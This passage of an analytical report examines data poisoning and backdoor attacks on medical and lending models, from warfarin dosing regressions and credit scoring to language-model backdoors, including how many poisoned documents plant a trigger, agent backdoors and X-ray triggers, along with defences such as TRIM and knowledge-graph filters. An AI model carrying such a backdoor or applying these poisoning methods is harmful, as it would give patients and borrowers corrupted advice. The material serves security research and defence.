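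Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on three public datasets. The health dataset came from the warfarin consortium and covered about 5,700 patients. The loan dataset came from Lending Club, a company that matched borrowers with individual lenders, and the model predicted each loan's interest rate. The third dataset covered 1,460 house sales. The researchers took 1,400 records from each dataset, split them equally into training, validation and test sets, and averaged the results of five runs. The poisoning rate ranged from 4 to 20 percent.

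The study concentrated on ridge regression and LASSO, two forms of linear regression that penalise large weights. At worst, poisoning made the mean squared error 155.7 times that of the clean model.

Their warfarin result needs care, because the paper summarises it in two ways. The introduction says that the attack changed the doses of 75 percent of patients by an average of 93.49 percent. A later summary says that it changed the doses of half the patients by an average of 139.31 percent. The table in the results section shows that neither figure is an average. They are quantiles of the change in dose for LASSO at a poisoning rate of 20 percent:

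| Share of patients | LASSO: dose changed by at least | Ridge: dose changed by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 37.20% | 31.54% |
| 75 percent | 93.49% | 87.50% |
| 50 percent | 139.31% | 150.99% |
| 25 percent | 224.08% | 274.18% |
| 10 percent | 358.89% | 459.63% |

The correct reading is worse for patients than either summary. A dose cannot fall by more than 100 percent unless the model recommends a negative amount, so at least half the changes were probably increases. If a patient should take 30 mg a week and the recommendation rose by the median amount for LASSO, about 140 percent, the patient would be told to take about 72 mg. At a poisoning rate of 8 percent, the median change was still 75.06 percent.

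Changes this large would be a poor way to harm patients secretly. Some patients do need 72 mg, so a physician might accept that figure once, but a clinic that saw most of its recommended doses double would soon stop using the calculator. The attack was designed to sabotage the whole system in this way.

The models were also unusually easy to corrupt. They were trained on about 467 records, a third of 1,400, so reaching a poisoning rate of 20 percent meant adding only about 117 false ones. The warfarin model had to fit 167 variables to those records after the researchers turned categories such as genotype into separate yes-or-no variables. The consortium's own model used 4,043 patients, so an attacker would have needed about 1,000 false records to reach the same rate.

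The loan results were less dramatic. With LASSO and a poisoning rate of 20 percent, the strongest gradient-based attack in the detailed comparison produced a mean squared error of 0.0376, with interest rates scaled from 0 to 1. The square root is 0.19, so the typical error was about a fifth of the range. An older baseline attack produced a mean squared error of 0.027, which corresponds to a typical error of about 16 percent of the range. The statistical attack did 11 percent better than the best gradient-based one in this case, despite using less information.

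Jagielski and colleagues explain that the loan data did not fit a straight line well, so the model made large errors even without poisoning, and the false records could add relatively little. This gives a lender little reassurance, because the added error was small only in a model that was already inaccurate. The results also do not show how poisoning would affect decisions to approve or refuse a loan, because the model predicted the price of loans that borrowers had already received.

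### Two percent of the warfarin records

Müller and colleagues tested an attacker who controlled a much smaller share of the data. They used Flip to add false records equal to 2 percent of the warfarin dataset, roughly what an average contributor supplied, and trained seven kinds of model. The errors below are mean absolute errors, apparently in milligrams a week. The last column shows the relative fall in acceptable doses, those within 20 percent of the true dose.

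| Model | Error, clean data | Error, 2% poisoned | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22.34% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22.31% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21.25% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21.07% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14.13% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11.41% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | −1.09% |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 21.07% |

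If the clean model gave 45 of every 100 patients an acceptable dose, the typical poisoned model would give one to about 35. The poisoned ridge model had an error of 10.99, almost the same as the 10.85 of support vector regression trained on clean data. A hospital that saw only the error could therefore easily conclude that its developers had picked a mediocre method.

The false records would be easier to spot than the damage they cause. If Flip gives dozens of low-dose patients the same maximum dose, a simple chart of the doses would show a spike. The experiment measured what happens when nobody looks at such a chart, and did not test how much damage an attacker could do with less extreme values.

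Huber regression's results barely changed because it limits how much each record can influence the fit. It squares errors below a chosen threshold, as usual, but above the threshold the penalty grows only in proportion to the error. In the worked example, with a threshold of 5 mg, Huber regression would give a slope of 9 instead of 2.5, and the recommendation at x = 4 would be 57 mg instead of 37.5 mg.

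Against the gradient-based attack, however, Jagielski and colleagues found that Huber regression made a poisoned ridge model's mean squared error on the house data 3.28 times larger than it was with no defence. This is probably because the Huber penalty limits the influence of a false dose but not of extreme values in the patient's other characteristics. Flip does not change those characteristics, whereas the gradient-based attack can choose them for maximum leverage. Huber regression is a sensible precaution for a warfarin model, since it did not reduce accuracy on the clean data, but a hospital could not rely on it against an attacker who can invent whole records.

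### TRIM and the number it needs

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM, which tries to fit the model using only records that are consistent with one another. The defender sets how many records to keep. TRIM fits the model to a random selection of that size and measures the model's error on every record, including those left out. It then keeps the required number of records with the smallest errors, refits, and repeats until the loss stops changing.

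The worked example has six records, and the defender wants to keep five. Suppose the random selection leaves out (1, 30). That record lies on the corrupted line, so the fit is still 27.5 + 2.5x. The largest error is 37.5 mg, for the false record (4, 0), compared with 22.5 mg for the genuine record (4, 60). TRIM drops the false record and refits the line to the other five, which restores 20 + 10x. Every genuine record then has an error of zero and the false one has an error of 60 mg, so the selection stays the same and the procedure ends.

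TRIM can also settle on the wrong line. If the first selection leaves out (4, 60), the fitted line is 32 − 2x, which slopes the wrong way. It misses (4, 60) by 36 mg but the false record by only 24 mg, so TRIM keeps the false record and discards the genuine one, however often it repeats the step. The other five possible first selections all lead to the correct line. A defender could guard against this error by running TRIM from several random starts and taking the fit with the smallest loss. Here the loss is zero for the correct line and 288 for the wrong one.

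Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM may find only a local minimum, a solution that no single step can improve, but their mathematical guarantee applies to the best possible selection of records. If there are α false records for every clean one, then on some group containing a fraction 1 − α of the clean records, the model fitted to that selection will have a mean squared error of at most (1 + α/(1 − α)) times the clean model's loss. For α = 0.2, the factor is 1.25, and the guarantee does not cover the remaining fifth of the clean records. If those records came mostly from patients with one uncommon gene variant, all those patients' doses could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

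In the experiments, TRIM did better than its guarantee requires. Its mean squared error was within 1 percent of the clean model's for ridge and LASSO on all three datasets, and it took about 0.02 seconds. But the researchers had told TRIM exactly how many false records there were. Müller and colleagues point out that a real defender would not know this number, and that it may be zero. Some false records stay in the data if the defender guesses too low, while too high a guess makes TRIM remove genuine patients' records, starting with those the model predicts worst. For warfarin, these would often be the records of patients who need unusually high doses.

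iTrim runs TRIM with several guesses at the number of false records and compares the training loss after each. The loss should fall steeply while false records remain and then level off. In the worked example, the mean squared error is 375 with no records removed, and zero with one or two removed. The published rule selects the first guess whose loss is almost the same as the previous one's. Here that means removing two records, the false one and a genuine one. This does no harm in the example because the remaining four lie on a perfect line, but in a real dataset it could remove a few genuine patients' records.

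On the poisoned warfarin data, iTrim reduced the median error from 11.07 to 8.51, and the median number of acceptable doses was the same as on clean data. Support vector regression recovered least, with an error of 11.19 compared with 10.85 on clean data. Müller and colleagues also tested TRIM and iTrim on 26 other datasets. TRIM assumed a poisoning rate of 14 percent, while iTrim searched rates up to 14 percent. iTrim performed better, especially when the true rate was much lower than 14 percent.

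These results are convincing for Flip, but Flip favours the defence because it gives false records the most extreme doses available, which produces a sharp bend in the training loss. If an attacker instead raised a few hundred doses from 24 to 40 mg, the false records' errors would be ordinary for warfarin, where even a clean model is wrong by 8.5 mg on average. The loss would decline gradually, and iTrim would have no clear place to stop. Such an attack would also do less damage per record, and neither study measures how much damage an attacker would have to forgo to stay hidden.

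### Patients' categories and logistic regression

More recent work has extended the two-level approach to models that estimate a risk. One such model is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant or that a borrower will default. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) studied an attacker who adds records with fixed labels and can choose only their other values.

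On a breast cancer dataset with about 205 training records, adding 10 false records reduced accuracy on new cases by 1.4 percentage points, and adding 41 reduced it by 9.9 points. The lower level of poisoning (5 percent of the clean records) did more damage on other datasets, reducing accuracy by 13.2 points for detecting forged banknotes and by 26 points for filtering spam. Costa and colleagues suggest several explanations for the differences but did not test them, so nobody can yet predict how vulnerable a given clinical dataset is.

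Their method does not prove that the attack it finds is the best one, so a better attack might do more damage. But their attacker can also enter values that no real patient could have. The breast cancer characteristics are scored in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the attack treats them as continuous. Gradient-based attacks on warfarin models have the same problem with genotypes, because a patient cannot have 0.4 of a gene variant. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) avoids this by making the attacker choose whole categories. According to Costa and colleagues, exact solutions were then possible only for toy examples, and larger problems needed a quick approximate method.

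An employee who labels cases can change labels but cannot invent patients. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that flipping 5 percent of the labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable if the attacker uses the model's gradients to choose which labels to flip. An ordinary labeller would not see those gradients, so a labeller would also need some access to training to carry out this attack.

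### Credit scores and decision trees

Published measurements of poisoning against credit scores are hard to find, particularly for boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an attacker who reverses the default labels of chosen borrowers so that a lender approves risky loans or refuses good ones. It reports that label poisoning reduced accuracy from 92.3 to 65.1 percent, but in a model that classifies small photographs. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) uses Lending Club data, but it covers evasion, in which attackers alter an application when the lender scores it, rather than poisoning.

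The closest measurement for lending is of accidental errors rather than deliberate poisoning. In *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, Maurino (2025) randomly swapped labels in a dataset of 28,637 loans and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of defaults that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. With 30 percent of labels swapped, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.56 for logistic regression and from 0.66 to 0.55 for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With 50 percent swapped, logistic regression scored almost zero, as expected when the labels contain no information.

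Maurino did not report results for boosted trees. He found that duplicating half the rows raised one model's score from 0.83 to 0.97, although the duplicates added no information about borrowers. This suggests that the study's smaller differences between models are not very reliable.

Studies of label flipping outside finance have produced conflicting results for tree models. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) randomly flipped labels in a malware dataset. Standard gradient boosting held up well, while two popular faster versions, XGBoost and LightGBM, did much worse, and the random forest was among the weakest models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which used images of digits and clothing, the random forest was the most stable. It lost less than one percentage point of accuracy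 with 20 percent of labels flipped, while logistic regression deteriorated visibly. The safest course for a lender is to test its own model on its own data.

The ranking changes again when the attacker targets only one person. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) used 30 datasets with up to 2,400 training records each. He copied the record of the person whose prediction he wanted to change, gave the copy the wrong label, and replaced one random training record with it. This reversed 98.7 percent of correct predictions about the targeted people for the random forest, 52 percent for CatBoost (a boosted-tree model) and 1.8 percent for logistic regression. The same copy with the correct label reversed none of them.

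The random forest's weakness probably comes from how it learns. Each tree trains on a random sample that includes any given record about 63 percent of the time. If the trees grow until they separate almost every record, those trained on the copy will give the target its false label, and 63 percent is enough to win the vote. Scattered errors rarely win such a vote, which may be why random forests can withstand many randomly flipped labels yet fail against one well-placed record. Logistic regression fits all 2,400 records with one set of weights, so a single record has little effect on anyone's prediction.

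Alparslan also tested two *tabular foundation models*, TabICL and TabPFN. Their developers train them in advance, mostly on artificial tables. A user then supplies a table of labelled records with each new case, and the model predicts from that table without further training. One false copy reversed 53 percent of TabICL's correct predictions and 65 percent of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed almost all of them. Accuracy on everyone else hardly changed, so an overall validation test would not reveal the attack.

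Alparslan notes that an exact copy is easy to catch by checking for duplicates before each prediction. The attacker must also know the target's details in advance, although loan applicants know their own. But these models remove one of the main practical obstacles to poisoning, which is having to wait for the developers to retrain. A bank clerk who could write to the table of past loans could add one false borrower before an application was scored and delete the record afterwards. The bank would find nothing wrong with the table unless it had kept a copy of what the model read.

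## How many poisoned records does a hidden trigger need?

The attacks described so far change a model's advice for many patients at once, or for one person whose details the attacker knows in advance. A backdoor changes the advice only when the input contains a trigger, so the attacker can choose victims after the model has passed its tests and gone into use. Whether one insider could plant a backdoor depends on how many false records it takes. Influential experiments published in October 2025 suggest that a few hundred are enough, however large the dataset. Those experiments used language models, and the number is much less certain for medical images.

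### How a model learns a trigger

The five patients from the earlier worked example have doses that follow the line 20 + 10x. Suppose each record also has a field t, such as a rarely used clinic code, and that t is 0 for all five. The attacker adds a sixth record with x = 2, t = 1 and a dose of 0 mg. Without the extra field, this record would lower every recommendation. With it, linear regression can fit all six records exactly:

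dose = 20 + 10x − 40t

Patients with t = 0 still get the right dose, while those with t = 1 get 40 mg too little. A neural network learns a trigger in an image in much the same way. A small mark that always accompanies one label is easier to learn than the faint shadow of pneumonia, and learning it barely reduces the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

A standard test set misses the backdoor because none of its patients has t = 1. Researchers therefore report two figures. *SoK* (2023), which compares triggers for image classifiers, defines the attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer. It defines the clean accuracy drop as the difference in accuracy on ordinary inputs between a clean model and the poisoned one. The attacker wants a high success rate and an accuracy drop close to zero.

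The sixth record has a false label, which someone could discover by checking the patient's chart. An attacker who cannot change labels can put the trigger on selected records whose labels are correct. Even a clean warfarin model often misses the true dose, so the attacker could set t = 1 only for patients who need less than the model predicts. The model would then learn to predict a lower dose whenever t = 1, although every dose in the data is true. This attack is harder to catch but weaker, because the trigger can only account for errors that the model was already making.

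### Why the number can matter more than the share

In the example, the false record alone determines the weight of −40, because t is 0 in every other record. A million more patients with t = 0 would not change the weight. This is the simplest reason a large dataset might offer no protection.

The usual penalty on large weights complicates matters. If the attacker adds p false records, the penalty is λ times the square of the weight, and the rest of the model stays fixed, the weight on t becomes

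−40 · p / (p + λ).

With a fixed λ, the attacker needs the same number of records regardless of the dataset's size. But if the developers average the errors instead of adding them up, the penalty in effect grows with the dataset. If λ is 1 percent of the number of genuine records, ten false records among 1,000 genuine ones give a weight of −20, and ten among 10,000 give only −3.6. So even in a simple model, the training method determines whether the number of poisoned records or their share of the dataset matters.

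The number of poisoned records needed also depends on the trigger. Genuine records hardly ever contain an artificial trigger, such as a mark on a scan or a meaningless phrase. A natural trigger, such as the patient's age group, appears in many genuine records, and those records have correct labels. If p false records and m genuine ones share the characteristic, then without a penalty the weight is about −40 · p / (p + m). With 250 false records, patients in the group would get about 33 mg too little if there were 50 genuine records, but only 0.1 mg too little if there were 100,000.

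An attacker who uses a natural trigger doesn't have to alter inputs later. But to harm a large group, the attacker must outweigh all the honest records from that group, and the number of those records grows with the dataset. The test set will also contain members of the group, so the developers could see the damage if they reported results for each group separately.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

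Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the effect of dataset size directly. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

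The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training text.

To measure success, they gave each model the openings of 300 documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

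perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of each of the N tokens, given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers judged that an increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, and this pattern was most consistent in the runs with 500.

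The researchers then tried a second behaviour, switching from English to German, in an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training from its halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In one version, where some steps contained only poisoned examples, the backdoor became strong after four such steps, or about 4,100 examples. So even if the number needed does not grow with the dataset, it is not 250 for every behaviour and every method of poisoning.

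Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger. GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern.

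The clean data in this experiment was ordinary, harmless instructions. The number of harmful requests paired with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The result therefore shows that adding unrelated data barely weakens a backdoor, which fits the dosing example. It provides little evidence about a natural trigger in a medical dataset, where much of the extra data would contradict the false records.

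Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly, over at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about why. They also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, although they tested this only on smaller models with a simple form of that training. A hospital would normally use a model that has already been through this stage, and a hospital employee is more likely to influence the last, local round of training than the original one. The result on fine-tuning is therefore more relevant to an insider attack than the result on 250 documents.

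The share of training data that is poisoned matters for general damage to a model, even if the number of poisoned records matters more for a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much a language model's perplexity on clean text rose as more of its training data was corrupted. The relative increase was roughly C · εᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a were fitted to the results and varied with the model's size and the length of training. This relationship helps explain why ordinary tests miss a backdoor that takes up a few millionths of the training text.

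### Behaviours that need more

Two studies from autumn 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned records matters, but they find that 250 is too few for more complicated behaviour. Both tested whether poisoning could make an agent, a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, take a harmful action only after a trigger.

In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. Earlier fine-tuning attacks had needed far fewer. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a common pattern in which tens of poisoned examples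 were enough.

The amount of clean data in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dataset size than the hundredfold increase in the Llama experiment. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss had success rates from 23 to 99.7 percent, so an insider who supplied just enough records could not be sure the trigger would work.

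Clean data did help to hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often took the harmful action without the trigger. Of the 36 successful backdoors with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 caused the harmful action on no more than 2 percent of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the other 27. Too many poisoned examples therefore make an attack easier to notice, which could constrain an attacker where a hospital has only a few hundred examples of its own.

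Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the original training text and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2025 experiments. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the success rate for a 4-billion-parameter model was 92.7 percent when the trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path, and 10.5 percent when it was a rare string of characters. These figures count a success if any of 32 attempts produced the harmful command. The single-attempt rates, 50.9 and 1.8 percent, are the better comparison for a physician who asks a model for advice once.

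With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs, on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, it was at most 1.4 percent. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, because Hu and colleagues tested a more complicated behaviour and measured it after extensive clean training. But nobody can apply the gibberish experiment's figure of 250 to a finished model that does something more useful to an attacker.

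The same study also provides some evidence that clean data can dilute the poison. With the rare trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave the attack a 20.8 percent success rate in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8 percent in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Larger models were easier to poison at a fixed poisoning rate, so the extra text may well have weakened the attack. However, these were single runs, and success rates in three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at the full 0.1 percent poisoning rate ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent.

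The style of the poisoned documents mattered even more. For the file-path trigger, documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7 percent success rate, while imitations of conversations with an agent produced 3.2 percent at the same poisoning rate. The number of poisoned records is therefore of little use without a description of how they were written.

The backdoor worked equally well on file paths that had not appeared in training, but that success may not carry over to natural triggers in medicine, such as age and sex. The paths contained a particular company's name, so they were probably rare in the clean text, and few clean documents would have taught the model a different response. Age and sex appear in almost every medical record, so clean records would probably give the model many examples that counteract the trigger.

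### Triggers on chest X-rays

The best-documented medical example is a chest X-ray experiment by Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. The trigger was a black square one to four pixels wide. Each training image with the trigger was falsely labelled as showing one chosen disease and no others. The attacker needed access to the dataset but not to the training process, much like an insider who can write to an image archive.

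The attack success rate was almost 100 percent for every size of square, counting a success as the model giving the chosen disease a probability of at least 0.6. The clean model did the same on 57 percent of the images, so the trigger added only about 43 percentage points. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, the clean model's figure was 27 percent and the poisoned models' figures were still close to 100. All these numbers are the highest from any stage of training, which raises the figures for both the attack and the clean model. The lowest figures were noticeably worse for the one- and two-pixel squares.

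On ordinary images, the poisoned models did about as well as the clean one. Their AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a disease than to one without it, was between 0.824 and 0.851, compared with 0.846 for the clean model. When one test image in a thousand contained the trigger, the AUROC was still 0.852, but it fell to 0.761 when one in ten did. The overall AUROC would therefore have revealed a backdoor that affected a tenth of patients, but not one used on only a few.

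The experiment did not test small counts, because the researchers put triggers on 40 percent of the training images. Even if they trained on only half the collection, they altered more than 22,000 images, which would take a technician about 12 years at five images a day. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies of backdoors mostly assumed poisoning rates of 5 percent or less, because an attacker outside the development team controls little of the data.

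### Do 100 to 500 samples suffice in medicine?

The few hundred poisoned samples that Abtahi and colleagues consider enough for a dataset of any size are, more exactly, 100 to 500. They support this with a table of six kinds of model, and cite five studies in its rows:

- Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*
- Rando and Tramèr (2023), *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*
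- Gu, Liu and colleagues (2019), *BadNets*
- Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*
- Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), *SleeperNets*

None of the five titles mentions medicine, and several rows do not fit the study beside them:

| Model and supposed medical use | Poisoned samples | Success rate | Study cited | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for documentation and diagnosis | 250–500 | 60–80% | Wan and colleagues | Model sizes and counts match the 2025 gibberish experiments instead, but dataset sizes do not |
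| Language model for decision support | 100–250 | 60–75% | Rando and Tramèr | Concerns compliance with harmful requests, not clinical advice |
| Convolutional network for radiology and pathology | 100–500 | 70–95% | Gu and colleagues | General study of neural networks |
| Vision transformer for medical images | 200–400 | 65–85% | Liu and colleagues | Published two years before vision transformers appeared |
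| Language model fine-tuned by several institutions | 250 | At least 60% | Wan and colleagues | Title concerns instruction tuning, not federated learning |
| Reinforcement learning agent for scheduling | 150–300 | 65–80% | Rathbun and colleagues | Right kind of model, but not a study of hospital scheduling |

The first row seems to mix sources. Souly and colleagues describe the cited study as an attack on T5, an older language model, in which 100 examples were enough to make chosen phrases carry a negative meaning. The row's range of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and its counts of 250 to 500 match Souly and colleagues' own pretraining experiments. But those experiments used 6 to 260 billion tokens, not the 1 to 100 million in the row. Souly and colleagues also measured a rise in perplexity, which cannot be converted into the row's success rate of 60 to 80 percent.

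The results in the vision transformer row cannot come from a 2018 paper, because researchers introduced this type of image model in 2020. Abtahi and colleagues list ten further studies for the table as a whole, without linking them to particular rows. Some of the figures may come from those studies, but a reader cannot trace the numbers to an experiment.

The claim about images matters most because the pneumonia detector scenario depends on it. Citing *BadNets*, Abtahi and colleagues state that image networks need about 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether they are trained on 10,000 images or a million. They attribute this to repetition. If training passes over the data three to five times, 250 poisoned images are used 750 to 1,250 times in total. But every clean image is also used three to five times, so repetition cannot explain why the clean images fail to dilute the poison. *Systematic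 Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that success varied widely with the architecture, the trigger and the methods used to prevent overfitting, which is hard to reconcile with a single range for all architectures.

The number of poisoned records needed may still be constant regardless of dataset size for image models with artificial triggers, since the reasoning from the dosing example also applies to them. Neither the table nor the X-ray experiment, which did not vary the size of its dataset, settles the question. A direct test would put the same 250 triggered scans into collections of 10,000, 100,000 and a million images.

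The claim is much weaker for subtle misdiagnosis. Gibberish, a sudden change of language and compliance with a harmful request are conspicuous, and the same kind of response serves the attacker whatever else the input contains. The imagined pneumonia detector has to miss one disease in one group of patients while reading everything else correctly. If a collection of a million images included 5,000 genuine pneumonia images from that group, they would outnumber 250 false ones by 20 to 1. A large network might memorise the false images, but memorising them would not make it miss pneumonia in new patients. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and the two studies of agents suggest that it does.

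The dispute hardly matters for small datasets. In Abtahi and colleagues' scenario about biased prescribing, a hospital adapts a model with 1,000 to 5,000 local examples. On either view, 250 false examples would put that model at risk, because they would make up at least 5 percent of the data. In a specialised collection of 10,000 images, they would make up about 2.5 percent, slightly more than the rate that worsened the warfarin doses. A few hundred records from an insider are therefore a credible threat to a small local model, but a much more speculative one to a detector trained on a million scans.

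## What changes when the advice comes from a language model?

Unlike a dosing equation, which returns only a number, a language model usually gives reasons for its advice, and these can make false advice sound well founded. *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes that language models often repeat health misinformation with long explanations in scientific language, which makes it more believable. As with the warfarin calculator, ordinary errors also make tampering harder to notice. In *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, summarised 100 emergency visits and only 33 percent of the summaries were free of errors.

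A language model takes in information in two ways. Training changes its parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. When someone uses the model, it also reads a context, which contains the question, the operator's standing instructions and any documents or patient notes the software has fetched. An attacker who poisons the context changes answers immediately, but only those that draw on the poisoned material, whereas poisoned parameters can affect every user.

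| Where the attacker intervenes | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Parameters | Ability to publish text that developers will collect |
| Fine-tuning examples | Parameters | Ability to write or edit the examples |
| Human feedback | Parameters | A job rating answers, or the ability to edit ratings |
| The model file | Parameters, without further training | Permission to replace the file |
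| Retrieved documents and notes | Context | Permission to add to the document collection or the patient's chart |
| Standing instructions | Context | Control of the operator's settings |

### Pretraining text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence the model at this stage, so a hospital employee has no particular advantage.

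The best-known medical test of training-data poisoning is a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber, Yang and colleagues, which AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises. The researchers used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours and used some to replace genuine text in the Pile, a public training collection that includes biomedical papers. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 percent) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. This took only 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each.

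A 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers could be relative or absolute. If a clean model gave 70 harmful answers in every 1,000, a relative increase of 4.8 percent would add about three, while an increase of 4.8 percentage points would add 48. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at the same poisoning rate, but this figure may include errors that a clean model would also make.

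The researchers estimated that an attack on the largest version of LLaMA 2 would require 40,000 articles costing less than $100, but they did not carry one out. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where some of them work, describes the misinformation as going into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which seems to be a misunderstanding, at least for LLaMA 2.

That estimate assumes that an attacker needs 20 times as many false articles for 20 times as much training text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, but they tested a trigger that nothing in the clean text contradicted. Vaccine misinformation competes with accurate articles about vaccines, and a larger collection contains more of those, so it is more plausible that the attacker needs a constant share of the text.

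The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, which mostly consist of exam questions. One likely reason is that the misinformation covered only a few topics, which make up a small part of a broad exam. Choosing from a list of answers is also a different task from writing advice, so a model might pass the exam and still make a false claim in a longer reply.

The researchers proposed replacing these tests with a filter that checks a model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a network of recorded medical relationships such as "ibuprofen interacts with warfarin". The filter flags any claims that the graph does not support. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* reports that the filter could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content. Of 70 harmful answers in 1,000, it would miss about seven. But if it also wrongly flagged a tenth of the 930 harmless answers, physicians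 would see 93 false alarms and only 63 correct warnings, and might soon ignore both.

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) points out that people build knowledge graphs from the scientific literature, so an attacker who corrupted enough of the literature could corrupt the graph too. A more immediate limitation is that a graph holds general facts, while clinical advice concerns a particular patient. For example, a graph may well support the true statement that vaccines can have side effects, even when a poisoned model uses it to discourage a healthy patient from getting a vaccine.

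### Fine-tuning examples

Hospital employees have more influence over fine-tuning, because a hospital may adapt a purchased or public model with its own examples. Each example pairs a question or patient note with the answer the model should learn to give. An attacker can write false answers and use another language model to make them fluent.

Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested data poisoning on BioGPT, a biomedical model with the same design as GPT-2. They attacked both the original model and a version they had trained on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. The poisoned examples answered questions about treatment but included a wrong term, such as mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy. When asked what to prescribe for diarrhoea, the poisoned model recommended mesna instead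 of loperamide and gave an invented explanation of how it would help.

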